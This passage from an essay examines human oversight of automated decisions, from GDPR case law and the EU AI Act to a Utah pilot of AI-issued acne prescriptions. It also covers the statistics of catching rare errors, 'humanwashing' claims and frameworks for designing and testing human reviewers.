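When a reviewer does enough that a decision no longer counts as solely automated, the person affected can have fewer rights. The Amsterdam court held that the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary in Dutch, criticises this because an algorithm can be crucial even when a human makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which granted a request for this information in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Article 86 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, partly fills the gap by giving people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on many high-risk systems, with or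 without a reviewer.

### From every patient to a sample

A pilot in Utah reduces the reviewer's role in planned stages. Since October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample.

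For the first hundred patients, a doctor can stop a bad prescription. For the 300th, the doctor can correct it, perhaps after the patient has started using it. By the 5,000th, the doctor is mainly checking the system and may never see a given patient's prescription.

The early stages can show that the AI doesn't make frequent mistakes, but they are much less able to rule out rare ones. If the physician finds no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 without an error, it could be as high as 0.6%. Suppose one patient in 200 has a condition that makes a treatment unsafe, and the AI handles that condition wrongly. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients has the condition, and an 8% chance that none of the first 500 does.

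The weekly sample would also be slow to reveal a problem. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and the physician checked 20 a week, she would have an 18% chance of seeing an error in any given week and would take between five and six weeks on average to find the first. This assumes she recognises every error she sees. In the first stage she approves what the AI has already proposed, a situation that produces automation bias, so a clean record may partly reflect her trust in the AI. Utah could check this by having a second physician prescribe for some of the same patients without seeing the AI's choice.

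The risks are fairly low because the AI chooses from so few treatments. The same schedule would be harder to justify in a benefits office, where a wrong refusal could leave a claimant unable to pay rent and the office might never learn of the mistake.

### Misleading claims and better designs

Nolla could truthfully advertise "physician oversight" at every stage of the pilot, although patients would get something different from that oversight at each stage. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of vagueness. They use the word for claims that make a system sound safe because there is a "human in the loop", and liken it to "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

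Wilson and colleagues trace part of the confusion to the word "loop". In a remotely controlled robot, information travels from the sensors to a person, whose instructions travel back to the machine, so the person is part of a loop. But people also say that a friend keeps them "in the loop", meaning only that they hear the news, usually without having to act on it. A company that uses the phrase may suggest the first meaning when its reviewer only receives information. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the human helps train the system or make decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether there is any evidence of that effect. If a human in decision-making has no evident effect, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing.

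Wilson and colleagues' test is useful, but it depends on which effects count. The studies they cite are about accuracy. A reviewer who rarely changes a decision may still listen to people and give them a reason they can use. An organisation could answer the test honestly by saying that its reviewers explain decisions but don't make them more accurate. Wilson and colleagues also don't measure how common misleading claims are. They propose surveying reviewers and observing their daily work to find out what reviewers do.

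Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and distinguish three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, she finds wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. At the highest, she and the system together do better than either would alone, so she must also leave correct outputs unchanged. If an organisation says only that a human oversees its software, it is unclear which level it is promising.

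They also offer a template for organisations to record their arrangements. In their example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist uses the tool, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance. The organisation also has to set aside time for the audits and give the radiologists a way to report problems. If the entry for time or authority is blank, or the time is as short as the 1.2 seconds at Cigna, the review is probably a token one.

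Faas and colleagues focus on the overseer's job itself, because bored or frustrated overseers may stop paying attention. Participants in their workshops wanted to know exactly what their role was, to understand what the AI was good and bad at, to contribute something meaningful and to talk to other overseers. The workshops involved only four groups, who each did the task once, and did not test whether meeting these wishes would help people catch more errors. But the wishes suggest that a credit officer who spends all day alone clicking "confirm" has a badly designed job, even if she has full authority to override the AI.

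An office could also test its reviewers. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images and recording how many the screeners notice. A benefits office could add files that it knows the software got wrong to a reviewer's usual work. It would also need to add files that it knows the software got right, because a reviewer who overrode everything would catch every error. The office could then use the override rates for the two sets to calculate whether she reduces errors overall. It would have to ask claimants whether she listens to them.
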